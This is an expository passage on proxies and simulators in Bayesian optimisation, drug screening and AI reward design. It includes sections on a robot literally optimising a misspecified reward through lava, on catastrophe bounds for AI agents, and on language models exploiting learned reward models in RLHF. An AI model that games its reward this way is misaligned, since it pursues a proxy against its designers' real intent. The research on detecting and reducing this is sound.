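The rule comes from the Pandora's box problem, which Weitzman solved in 1979. Someone faces closed boxes with independent, uncertain prizes, pays to open each one, and finally keeps a single prize from an opened box. Each box has a fair value g, the prize already in hand at which opening the box would exactly break even:

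E[max(f(x) − g, 0)] = c(x)

The best strategy is to open boxes in order of fair value, highest first, and stop once the best prize found exceeds the fair value of every closed box. If each test costs 0.1 and the errors of A and B are independent with a standard deviation of 2, A has a fair value of 12.5 and B has one of 11.5. The engineer tests A first and builds it if the result is above 11.5, which has a probability of a little under a quarter. Otherwise she tests B.

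In this problem she may not take an unopened box. That fits a company that has to test any product before selling it. The engineer in the earlier examples, however, could build a design untested, and in that case expected improvement overstates the value of a test. Suppose A reads 8 and her estimate for B is 9. The expected improvement from testing B is 1.40, but she can expect 1 point of that from building B untested, so the test itself is worth 0.40. If a test costs 1, she would test B under Xie and colleagues' rule, but building B immediately is better.

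With correlated designs, Weitzman's strategy is no longer exactly optimal. Xie and colleagues prove that their rule, combined with either of two matching ways of choosing designs, does no worse on average than stopping after the first evaluation. They describe this as the first guarantee of its kind for Bayesian optimisation. The guarantee is modest, but it also limits the expected cost of testing. If the first design is on average 5 points short of the best and each test costs 0.1, that expected cost is at most 5.1 points, or 51 tests. The averages are over functions drawn from the prior, so the guarantee depends on a correct model, as does the theorem on free information.

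Their experiments suggest that the rule usually does better than guaranteed. On artificial functions with eight parameters, its total of regret and cost was close to that of the best stopping time chosen in hindsight. On 35 data sets for tuning machine-learning models, where the prior was not exactly right, the rule ranked among the best three of seven on 21 to 28 of them, depending on the weight given to time and the method for choosing designs. In another benchmark, simple heuristics, including one that stops after five evaluations without an improvement, did better on two of three data sets. When combined with other ways of choosing designs, the rule often failed to stop before the limit of 200 evaluations.

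The method is hard to apply directly to physical tests for two reasons. First, Xie and colleagues do not let any rule stop during the first twenty evaluations, because the fitted model fluctuates too much early on, so the rules cannot help a designer who can afford only five tests. Second, they leave noisy evaluations and cheaper sources for future work, so their theory does not yet cover the choice between a simulator and a laboratory. For problems with several sources, they cite a 2025 method by Foumani and Bostanabad that stops when the estimated optimum of the most accurate source has stayed stable over several iterations. That method is close to what Marco and colleagues did by hand in 2017, and it still does not weigh the value of the next test against its cost.

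## When the measured quantity is itself a proxy

The calculations so far have assumed that a physical test measures the true objective, apart from noise, but often it measures a more convenient proxy. A chemist looking for a drug may use a docking program to score how well each molecule should fit a target protein, then run a laboratory assay to measure how strongly the best-scoring molecules bind. Her aim is to make patients better, and a molecule that binds tightly may do nothing for them if the protein matters less to the disease than she thought.

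### The two parts of the gap

Write q(x) for the quantity that the test measures, averaged over noise. The gap between the true objective and the simulator's score then has two parts:

f(x) − s(x) = [f(x) − q(x)] + [q(x) − s(x)]

For the chemist, s is the docking score, q is the binding strength and f is the benefit to patients, all converted to one scale. The first bracket is the objective error, which was zero in the earlier examples. Here it remains even if she measures binding perfectly. The second bracket is the discrepancy δ(x), which she can learn about by comparing docking scores with assay results.

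Suppose a designer has a molecule's docking score and gives the objective error a variance of 9, the discrepancy an independent variance of 4 and the assay noise a variance of 1. Her variance for the benefit to patients starts at 13. One assay reduces the discrepancy's variance from 4 to 0.8, which brings the total to 9.8. A thousand assays would bring it to about 9.0, and no number of assays could reduce it below 9. A single test with the same noise that measured the benefit itself would reduce the variance from 13 to 0.93.

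If she believed that tight binders tend to have a particular objective error, she would also learn something about the first bracket from an assay. But she could only have learned of that tendency from molecules whose effect on patients she already knew.

Even a trial in people can measure a proxy, as when it records only blood pressure but the aim is to prevent strokes. The optimizer's curse also returns, because choosing molecules by their assay results favours those whose objective error makes them look better than they are, and a fresh assay would repeat that error. The value of information therefore depends on how far an assay would move the chemist's estimate of f, not of q.

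### How well one measure predicts another

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a decision-theoretic model of drug discovery around this problem. They define a measure's predictive validity as the degree to which, given large samples, it would rank candidates in the same order as a more definitive reference measure, and they model it as the correlation coefficient ρ between the two. They distinguish validity from reliability, which is the agreement between repeated measurements. A larger sample can improve reliability without improving validity.

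In the simplest version, each candidate has a score Y on the cheap measure and a score R on the reference, both with a standard normal distribution. The company accepts candidates with Y above a threshold y_t, and a candidate is good if R is above a threshold r_t. The proportion of accepted candidates that are good is

P(Y ≥ y_t and R ≥ r_t) / P(Y ≥ y_t)

A stricter threshold needs more screening, since a company that accepts only the top thousandth must screen about a thousand candidates for each one it accepts. If one candidate in a hundred is good, the formula gives these percentages of good candidates among those accepted:

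| Correlation, ρ | Accept 1 in 1,000 | Accept 1 in 10,000 | Accept 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 35 | 46 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many candidates, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 helps more than screening a hundred times as many. With a correlation of 0.1, extra screening achieves almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley also find that, over much of the range they study, a change of 0.1 in the correlation outweighs a tenfold change in the number of candidates screened and can offset even a hundredfold change. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise.

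Adding screening steps is a poor substitute for validity. In another of their examples, a tenth of the candidates are good, and each step has a threshold that a tenth of the original candidates would pass. One step with a correlation of 0.9 requires screening 14 candidates for each good one found. Two steps with correlations of 0.7 each require screening 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 each require screening 70.

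These results assume normal distributions and fixed thresholds. Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with other distributions, and the results were often similar but sometimes different. The assumption of normality matters most at the extremes, because it treats the cheap measure as equally informative about the very best scores and ordinary ones. If an assay fails among the tightest binders, as the straight-line model failed at its highest predictions, the table overstates the benefit of screening more molecules.

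Scannell and Bosley use the model to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while screening became much cheaper. They hypothesize that researchers used up the most valid disease models by finding good treatments with them, then moved on to diseases with worse models. The calculation shows that a modest fall in validity could have had such an effect, but not that validity fell.

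Companies judge nearly every stage of drug discovery by the next stage, which is itself a proxy. Suppose docking scores have a correlation of 0.8 with assay results, and assay results have a correlation of 0.3 with benefit to patients. The docking program looks excellent when judged by the assay, but the correlation between its scores and benefit could be anything from −0.33 to 0.81. If docking scores are related to benefit only through the binding that the assay measures, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

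Results in animals often fail to carry over to people. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a review, cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomised human trials. For stroke, it reports no evidence that animal results carried over. Objective error may not explain all these failures. Some of the results may have been wrong even about animals, since the review also cites estimates that 75 to 90 per cent of preclinical results in high-profile journals could not be reproduced.

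### Treating the stated objective as evidence

A designer can also introduce objective error when she writes down what she wants. Her formula usually covers the situations she had in mind, but an optimiser may find others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one, and interpret it in light of the setting the designer wrote it for.

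In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so she leaves it out of the reward. A robot that optimizes this reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

The reward for a path ξ is wᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the path's features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and w gives a weight to each. Alice states the weights w̃, while the true weights w* are unknown. The method assumes that she is more likely to choose weights that produce good behaviour in the training setting M̃:

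P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

The average is over the paths the robot would take in M̃ if it optimised w̃, and β expresses how good Alice is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the true weights are w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior and φ̃ is the average feature list of those paths. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have stated. Calculating it takes a lot of computation because each alternative reward means solving a new planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

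Since the training setting contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever weights Alice states. Her choice therefore provides no evidence about the lava weight, and the posterior for that weight is the same as its prior. Her choice does provide evidence about the grass weight, because a different grass weight could have changed the robot's path.

The robot still needs a rule for acting on this uncertainty. Suppose a short cut crosses two lava cells and saves 0.6 points of travel. The weight of a lava cell could be −5, 0 or 5, with equal probability. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises the expected reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst case:

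ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over w of wᵀφ(ξ)

In the worst case, the shortcut gains 0.6 and loses 10, so the robot goes around. A variant that takes the worst case separately at each step is more cautious, and it was more robust in a preliminary comparison. Both rules need a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which path has the best worst case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that identified lava. In another, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. In the hardest versions, the robot received only 50 numbers per cell and had no lava detector. Robots using the method entered lava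 less often than robots that optimised the stated reward literally. The method worked best when the stated reward was a linear function of the raw observations, and both methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target.

This evidence comes from small artificial maps, with simulated designers in place of people. The method also has limits that would matter in practice. Its worst-case rule avoids everything unfamiliar, so the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. It requires rewards that are linear in the features and a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Its error model is simple and doesn't allow for designers who repeatedly make the same kind of mistake.

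Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be essential. The posterior shows where to ask them. Alice could state the sign of the lava weight in one sentence, but no number of measurements of the robot's speed across lava would reveal it. A later paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps the central assumption about designers but requires only a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior, so the idea does not depend on linear rewards.

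### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are much less optimistic about objectives that a designer fixes in advance. They model the true reward r\* as a random function that gives each possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy r̂ that contains some information about r\*. An AI agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

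They compare the result with two baselines. V₀ is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot following such a policy would probably fall over and lie still. V̄ is the best expected true reward from fully optimising an arbitrary reward function, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that true reward. They consider cases where V̄ is far below V₀, because a capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

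Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to reach V† on average:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left-hand side is the mutual information, in bits, between the true reward and the proxy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, here two biased coins with these chances of heads. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If each outcome is rarely attainable, the designer has to identify many safe ones so that the agent can reach at least one.

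For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach a terabyte with V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The size of the theorem's bound therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem takes as given.

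The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. Under the second assumption, a designer who learns that one outcome is terrible learns nothing about an almost identical one, whereas a Gaussian process treats the rewards of similar outcomes as correlated.

A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes that share a reward, so p is now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a broad group such as "no blackout" probably has an attainable member in almost every environment, which would make p close to 1 and the bound small.

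This model differs from Lavaland partly in whether a familiar option remains available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot can usually find a path in the test map similar to those in training, so it has a safe choice to fall back on. In the catastrophe model, any particular outcome the designer has approved is probably unreachable.

A third, more encouraging theorem applies when the agent may move only a limited distance from the best uninformed policies in pursuit of proxy reward. If those policies are not all equally good in reality, any positive amount of information is enough for some proxy, optimised to some degree, to beat V₀. An engineer who compares a hundred variations of a working product is optimising in roughly this limited way. Marklund and colleagues also propose updating the proxy as the designer sees the agent's results. Their main theorem doesn't cover this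 because it assumes the proxy is fixed in advance.

### Rewards learned from human judgements

Developers of language models usually learn the proxy from data instead of specifying it by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score highly on the reward model. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that with more training, the reward model's score diverged from that of a stronger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. Because the gold model was also a proxy, the experiment measured the first reward model's error relative to the gold model, not relative to human judgement.

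A common remedy is to lower the reward where the model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several versions of this from one formula:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The average is over the possible rewards r for an answer, and a smaller β means more caution. When β is very large, r̃ is close to the mean reward. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest possible reward, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' worst-case rule. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals μ − σ²/(2β), so higher variance lowers it.

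The variance penalty can be inaccurate for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the sample variance is 0.71. With β = 0.2, the exact formula gives −0.68, but the variance penalty gives −1.18, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Small ensembles also estimate variance badly, with a relative error of about 71 per cent for five members.

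Hahami and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they review earlier studies that found cautious scoring reduced the exploitation of reward models. They stress that a variance penalty helps only if the variance tracks the model's real uncertainty, and the models in an ensemble can share errors. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer long ones, more comparisons will make the reward model more certain of their preferences, including the one for length, so its variance will fall while the objective error remains.

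*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that none was best in every case. The size and prior training of the underlying language model mattered most. The gains from size diminished as models grew, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. The paper scored the estimates against human preference data but did not test whether they improve a language model trained with them.

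*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) claims a benefit in training from discounting rewards when an ensemble or the human annotators disagree. It reports almost no safety violations with 10 to 30 per cent random noise in the annotations, while other methods got steadily worse. However, random noise is easier to handle than a bias all the annotators share, because a shared bias would not make them disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds reward uncertainty into training, using either ensembles or prompts to language models to estimate it, and both kinds of estimate could miss a shared bias for the same reason.

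### Tests that can reveal objective error

The most direct test is to let the people concerned judge real outcomes. Patients can report whether a treatment has improved their lives, and operators can say whether a new controller makes a machine easier to run. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI agent should ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from her reactions to what it does. These judgements can be noisy, and people can judge only what they notice. Their ratings of how convincing an answer sounds are another proxy, but they can say whether the answer worked once they have acted on it.

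A longer follow-up can expose errors that immediate judgements miss. If the engineer wants a pump that works for ten years, its output on the first day is only a proxy. A design with high output may wear out early, and repeating the first-day test would never show this. Follow-up delays the decision, but she can often start by comparing the first-day results of pumps already in use with their service records.

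In medicine, Scannell and Bosley similarly recommend running collections of known drugs through the same screening models to see how well the models predict the drugs' effects in people. This requires many drugs. If the true correlation is 0.4, an estimate from 20 drugs has a standard error of about 0.19, too large to distinguish 0.4 from 0.5, a difference that matters, as the table above shows. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take nearly 300 drugs, more than exist for most diseases. Scannell and Bosley accept that estimates of validity will be educated guesses at best.

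As with several simulators, a second measure can help sooner if its errors are independent of the first measure's. If an assay and an animal study share exactly the same bias, the chemist learns no more from running both than from repeating one. If their results differ by more than noise can explain, at least one is biased, but agreement is reassuring only if she has reason to think their biases differ.

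How she combines the measures also matters. Scannell and Bosley show that requiring candidates to pass a second test can lower the proportion of good ones among those accepted, if the second measure correlates strongly with the first but weakly with the reference. Seeing the second result could not hurt a chemist on average if she weighed both results correctly, but she does not do that when she applies a fixed pass mark to each. Measures that correlate weakly with each other work better, but few candidates score well on all of them, so she will have to screen more molecules.

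## Controlled benchmarks of good and misleading proxies

In a controlled benchmark, researchers already know the true objective, so they can check how well a proxy predicts it. A chemist can rarely do the same for an assay that is meant to predict the benefit to patients. The true objective may be a mathematical function with a known maximum or a table of measurements for a set of molecules. Each evaluation uses up part of the optimiser's fixed budget. Evaluating the true objective stands in for a physical test, although it only involves computing a formula or looking up a number.

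### An irrelevant proxy

Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, maximised the Hartmann function, a standard test problem with six design parameters. Each test used 1 unit of the evaluation budget, and each proxy evaluation used 0.2. The proxy was a biased copy of the Hartmann function in one version of the experiment and the unrelated Rosenbrock function in the other. They ran two optimisers 100 times on each version. Both optimisers chose evaluations by an entropy rule, but one could use both tests and the proxy, while the other could only run tests.

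The optimiser that used both sources reduced its regret faster than tests alone when the proxy was related, but with the irrelevant proxy it did worse and never caught up. It kept spending a large share of its evaluations on the irrelevant proxy, and Mikkola and colleagues suspect that it took too long to learn that the two functions were unrelated. Even when they raised the cost of that proxy to 0.8, the optimiser spent 82 per cent of its budget on it.

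The statistical model may be partly to blame. It multiplies an ordinary kernel over designs by a factor for the two sources:

k(ℓ, ℓ′) = c + (1 − ℓ)ᵖ (1 − ℓ′)ᵖ

Here ℓ is 1 for the true objective, and the user gives the proxy a lower number to express how far to trust it. The optimiser estimates c and p from the data. The second term is zero whenever either source is the true objective. Relative to the kernel over designs, the true objective therefore has variance c, its covariance with the proxy is also c, and the proxy has variance c + (1 − ℓ)²ᵖ. This amounts to treating the proxy as the truth plus an independent bias, as Poloczek and colleagues do. The squared correlation between the two sources is then

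c / [c + (1 − ℓ)²ᵖ]

which is the variance of the truth divided by the variance of the proxy. For design C, whose true objective had a variance of 12 and whose score had a variance of 16, it would be 0.75. No setting of this model describes a proxy that varies as much as the truth but is unrelated to it.

The user's trust in the proxy also matters. When Mikkola and colleagues raised ℓ for the irrelevant proxy from 0.1 towards 0.8, the search failed. Setting ℓ too high hurt the search even when the proxy was related. Two other statistical models gave similar results, but one was Poloczek and colleagues' model, which makes the same assumption about the bias.

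Benchmarks can also make a method look more robust than it is if the proxy's error is small. Mikkola and colleagues made a proxy by adding a sine wave to a two-parameter Rosenbrock function, with the wave as large as the function's mean. They point out that Poloczek and colleagues had run a similar experiment with a wave 200 times smaller than the mean.

### A guard against bad proxies

Mikkola and colleagues' remedy is to run a cautious optimiser alongside the one that uses both sources. The cautious optimiser has its own Gaussian process and only ever proposes tests. Each round has four steps:

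1. The cautious optimiser proposes a design to test, and the two-source optimiser proposes a design and a source.
2. The guard checks whether the two-source model already predicts the cautious proposal well. Its standard deviation for the true objective at that design must be at most c₁.
3. The guard checks whether the two-source proposal is worth making. The information it is expected to give about the best achievable performance, divided by its cost, must be at least c₂.
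4. If both conditions hold, the two-source proposal goes ahead. Otherwise the cautious test does.

When the two-source proposal goes ahead, the cautious optimiser's proposed test is not run, but the optimiser still needs a result for it. The guard supplies the two-source model's prediction, which Mikkola and colleagues call a pseudo-observation. Suppose performance runs from 0 to 1, c₁ is 0.05, and the cautious optimiser proposes testing design D, for which the two-source model predicts 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The guard can skip the test, record 0.62 as if someone had measured it, and spend the money on simulating another design. At the end of the search, the guard tests the design with the highest prediction among those whose standard deviation is at most c₁, so the final choice never rests on a pseudo-observation alone.

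The user can derive c₁ from an acceptable error ε in a pseudo-observation and a probability q of staying within it:

c₁ = ε / √(−2 log(1 − q))

For an error ε of 0.1 and a probability of 90 per cent, c₁ is about 0.05. To choose ε, the user has to know the scale of the true objective well enough to judge what error is small. The other threshold, c₂, has no comparable theoretical basis. Mikkola and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.1 in their main experiments, which for c₂ was about 15 per cent of the largest possible information gain. If c₁ is zero, the guard only runs tests. If c₂ is zero, raising c₁ soon makes the guard behave like the unguarded optimiser.

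Their "No harm" theorem compares the guarded search with tests alone. If the guarded search has enough budget for one extra test, then with high probability

regret with the guard ≤ regret with tests alone + ε max{T M dᵀ⁺¹, 2}

where T is the number of tests the budget allows, d is the number of design parameters (here the superscript is a power), and M measures how strongly small changes in the data affect later proposals. M is at least 1, so with six parameters and five tests the factor is at least 5 × 6⁶, or about 233,000. With an ε of 0.1, the theorem would permit a far greater loss than the Hartmann function allows. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is useful only in the first few rounds.

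The theorem also assumes that the kernel is known, including the part that links the two sources, which determines how far to trust the proxy. In the experiments, the optimiser had to estimate this link from data, and the unguarded method went wrong at that step. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the guard than the theorem is.

On the Hartmann function, the guarded search performed similarly to a search using tests alone when the proxy was irrelevant, and better when the proxy was related. With three proxies of varying quality, the unguarded optimisers used around 40 per cent of their evaluations on proxies that were irrelevant or not worth the resources they used, while the guarded ones largely avoided these proxies. The same experiment on the Branin function showed a significant improvement for only one of three acquisition rules.

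Guarding against a misleading proxy can also slow the search when the proxy is good. In one task, the true objective was the accuracy of a prediction program built from 100 small models. The proxy, a version with only 10, was excellent and used a tenth as much of the budget per evaluation. The guarded search kept up with the unguarded one under one acquisition rule, but under another it fell behind in the second half of the budget. An engineer who has good evidence for her simulator could therefore get worse results by using the guard.

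### How much a good proxy saves

Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, which they revised in 2025, measured the benefit in money instead of regret. They run a search that uses only tests and note its highest and lowest regret. The target is the regret at which that search has closed 90 per cent of the gap between the two. If tests alone need a budget b_test to reach the target and the mixed search needs b_mix, the saving is

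Δ = (b_test − b_mix) / b_test

For example, if tests alone reduce regret from 10 to 0, the target is a regret of 1. If tests alone reach it after using 20 units of budget and the mixed search reaches it after using 8, Δ is 0.6. A negative Δ means the mixed search used more budget. If the mixed search never reaches the target, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues set Δ to −1. They average Δ over 20 runs, so a value near zero could mean that the two searches used similar budgets in every run, or that large savings in some runs offset failures in others.

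They describe a proxy by its cost ratio and its R², the share of the variance in the true objective that a straight-line fit to the proxy explains. Two of their problems are the synthetic functions Branin and Park, which have two and four parameters. The other three use real data. One searches 608 porous materials for the best at separating xenon from krypton, using a 15-minute approximation as the proxy for a 230-minute simulation. The other two compare laboratory measurements of molecules with calculations, one of solvation energy and one of polarisability, which is how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons.

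| Task | Cost ratio | R² | Saving, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, good proxy | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Park, good proxy | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Branin, poor proxy | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Park, poor proxy | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Porous materials | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Solvation energy | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Polarisability | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Polarisability, degraded proxy | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.07 or −1 |

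The good proxies saved between a third and two thirds of the budget. In the last row, the saving was 0.07 with an entropy rule and −1 with expected improvement, which suggests that hardly any of the expected-improvement runs reached the target. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues changed both the cost and the R² in that task, so we can't tell which change reduced the savings. They also varied the two separately on the synthetic functions, and savings fell as the proxy became more expensive and as it became less informative.

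The savings depend on the 90 per cent target. On the synthetic functions, Δ was negative both when the target was very easy and when it was the best regret that tests alone ever reached. Early in the search, a mixed strategy has spent money on simulations, which cannot lower the regret because only tests count towards it. Late in the search, an optimiser that keeps using the proxy may have fewer tests left for the final improvements. A designer who needs a good design quickly can therefore expect more from a proxy than a designer who needs the best possible design.

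The choice of acquisition rule can matter as much as the proxy. Expected improvement was the rule that failed on the degraded polarisability task. *Inverse Design of Cellular Composites for Targeted Nonlinear Mechanical Response* (2026) tested multi-fidelity rules on versions of the Hartmann and Branin functions. There, expected improvement was far ahead on Branin, while the entropy and confidence-bound rules did about as well on average as tests alone.

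Based on their results, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that a proxy should be used if its cost ratio is below about 0.1 and its R² is above about 0.8, and that otherwise only tests should be run. They note that following it does not guarantee a saving. Three of them work for a company that sells software for automated laboratories, though they report the failures as plainly as the successes.

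The cost threshold is not strict, since they saved 56 per cent on the polarisability task at a cost ratio of 0.167. The R² threshold is harder to use. They calculated R² from evaluations of both sources at 100 designs, but the whole budget for their chemistry tasks was equivalent to only 30 or 50 tests. They suggest estimating R² from the first few evaluations instead. However, the initial sample in their runs contained about two tests, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Even with ten tests and a true R² of 0.81, a standard 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.95.

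### Agreement where it matters

R² also measures agreement over all designs, whereas the designer's choice depends on the best ones. In an earlier example, the design that a straight-line model predicted to be best was worthless, even though the model explained 96 per cent of the variance in performance and would easily have passed the R² threshold.

Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, found the same problem in real data. They reused Sabanza-Gil and colleagues' tasks, added two more, and examined what would happen if a designer simply tested the candidates with the highest proxy scores. This worked almost perfectly for polarisability, with a regret of at most 0.09, but left a regret of 4.52 for the porous materials, even though the proxy's R² was about 0.99 for both. Lee and colleagues describe this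 as a fifty-fold difference, but the ratio means little because the two regrets are in different units. Still, the proxy ranked the best molecules at the top and failed to do so for the best porous materials. Only 2 of the 608 materials come within 1 per cent of the optimum, so a small ranking error is enough to miss them.

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues also found their largest saving with the porous materials. A proxy that is accurate overall can rule out most of the materials without testing them, and tests can then correct its ranking of the rest. A high R² is therefore some evidence that simulations will help the search, but it doesn't show that the designer can skip the tests and build the material with the best simulated score.

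Lee and colleagues also tested the two kinds of agreement separately, using 126 artificial proxies for the polarisability data. The proxies' R² ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9, and their top tens included anywhere from none to all of the true top ten. They compared a standard Gaussian process with neural networks that first learn the proxy and then a correction to it. The networks' advantage grew steeply as the top-ten overlap fell, but hardly changed with R². This experiment compares ways of modelling a proxy, so it does not directly test when a proxy is worth using. It also uses artificial errors in a single data set.

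The two studies got different results with Gaussian processes on the porous materials. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues' mixed search came close to zero regret early on. In Lee and colleagues' runs, a Gaussian process from the same software library finished with a regret of 6.55, which is worse than testing the materials the proxy ranked highest, while the best network finished at 0.41. Both studies used a budget equivalent to 30 tests, but Lee and colleagues fixed the schedule at 15 simulations per test, whereas Sabanza-Gil and colleagues let the optimiser set the schedule, and it ran about four simulations per test. The studies also used different methods to distinguish the data sources in the model. Either difference could account for much of the gap, so Lee and colleagues' result is weak evidence against Gaussian processes in general.

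Lee and colleagues found that methods with better-calibrated uncertainty did not find better designs. On the porous materials, one network had a regret of 0.88 when it tested the designs with the best predictions and 6.13 when its uncertainty guided the search. This seems to undermine the case for representing uncertainty at all, but the uncertainty came from the part of the network trained on the proxy, and the study measured calibration against the proxy as well. The uncertainty therefore mainly reflected doubt about what the simulator would return, which Marco and colleagues had called irrelevant in itself, and captured little of the discrepancy. Even so, it helped with solvation energy and polarisability, where a rule that acts on random draws from the model's uncertainty beat the greedy choice for all eleven networks.

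### A rough proxy that costs almost nothing

A fixed R² threshold is also too simple because a very fast proxy can be worth using even if it is rather inaccurate. In *Bayesian optimization of laser-plasma accelerators assisted by reduced physical models*, Ferran Pousa, Jalas and colleagues (2022) optimised a device in which a laser pulse drives a wave through plasma and the wave accelerates electrons. They varied four properties of the electron bunch to get high charge and energy with little spread in energy. The true objective was a detailed simulation that took about 40 minutes, and the proxy was a simplified simulation that took about 3 minutes.

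Their computer could run 96 simplified simulations or 3 detailed ones at once. In each round, the optimiser chose the 96 most promising designs, ran the simplified simulations, updated its model, and ran detailed simulations of the best 3. On average over six runs, it reached a score of 280 in about 6 hours, compared with about 45 hours using detailed simulations alone. The squared correlation between the two simulators was 0.82, even though the team had deliberately given the electron bunch an asymmetry that only the detailed simulator could fully represent.

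They then made the proxy worse by lowering its resolution, and ran 24 simplified simulations per round. With a squared correlation of 0.57, the mixed search was still much faster than detailed simulations alone. It became slower only when the correlation was about 0.001, and even then it moved towards the optimum.

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues' rule would have rejected the proxy with a squared correlation of 0.57. It was worth using here because it ran so quickly that even a weak hint about where to look was useful. A round of 24 simplified simulations took 3 minutes and a round of 3 detailed ones took 40, so each simplified run took about a hundredth as long as a detailed one.

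Two features of the method probably explain why the useless proxy did less harm than in Mikkola and colleagues' experiment. The optimiser had to run 3 detailed simulations in every round, so it could not rely on the proxy alone. Its statistical model also estimated the correlation between the sources freely, so the estimate could be zero. An engineer could adopt both precautions without using Mikkola and colleagues' guard, by reserving part of every round for physical tests and choosing a model that allows a correlation of zero.

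The optimiser's own computing time also increased with the number of simulations it used. It took up about half of a 40-hour run with 96 simulations per round, compared with about 2 per cent with 12 per round. Rounds of 24 reached good designs about as quickly as rounds of 96.

### Training across possible simulators

When tests are very scarce, a designer can do much of the planning before the first one. *Sequential Design of Genetic Circuits Under Uncertainty With Reinforcement Learning* (Kobiela, Oyarzún and Gutmann, 2026) trains a neural network to plan a series of five experiments. In each training run, the simulator's unknown parameters are drawn from a prior, and the network proposes a design and receives the simulated result before proposing the next one. The network is not given the parameters, so it has to adapt to them through the results. Once trained, it can propose the next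 experiment immediately, without refitting a model.

In one task, the network chose how strongly to switch on a foreign gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. Switching the gene on more strongly produces more protein until it overloads the cell. The point at which this happens depends on three parameters that may differ between laboratories. The network always began with the same setting, because it had no results yet, and then adjusted it. Across 1,000 sets of parameters, its regret was low in the last three of the five experiments. In a comparison on 100 sets, it also tended to produce more protein than Bayesian optimisation at every step.

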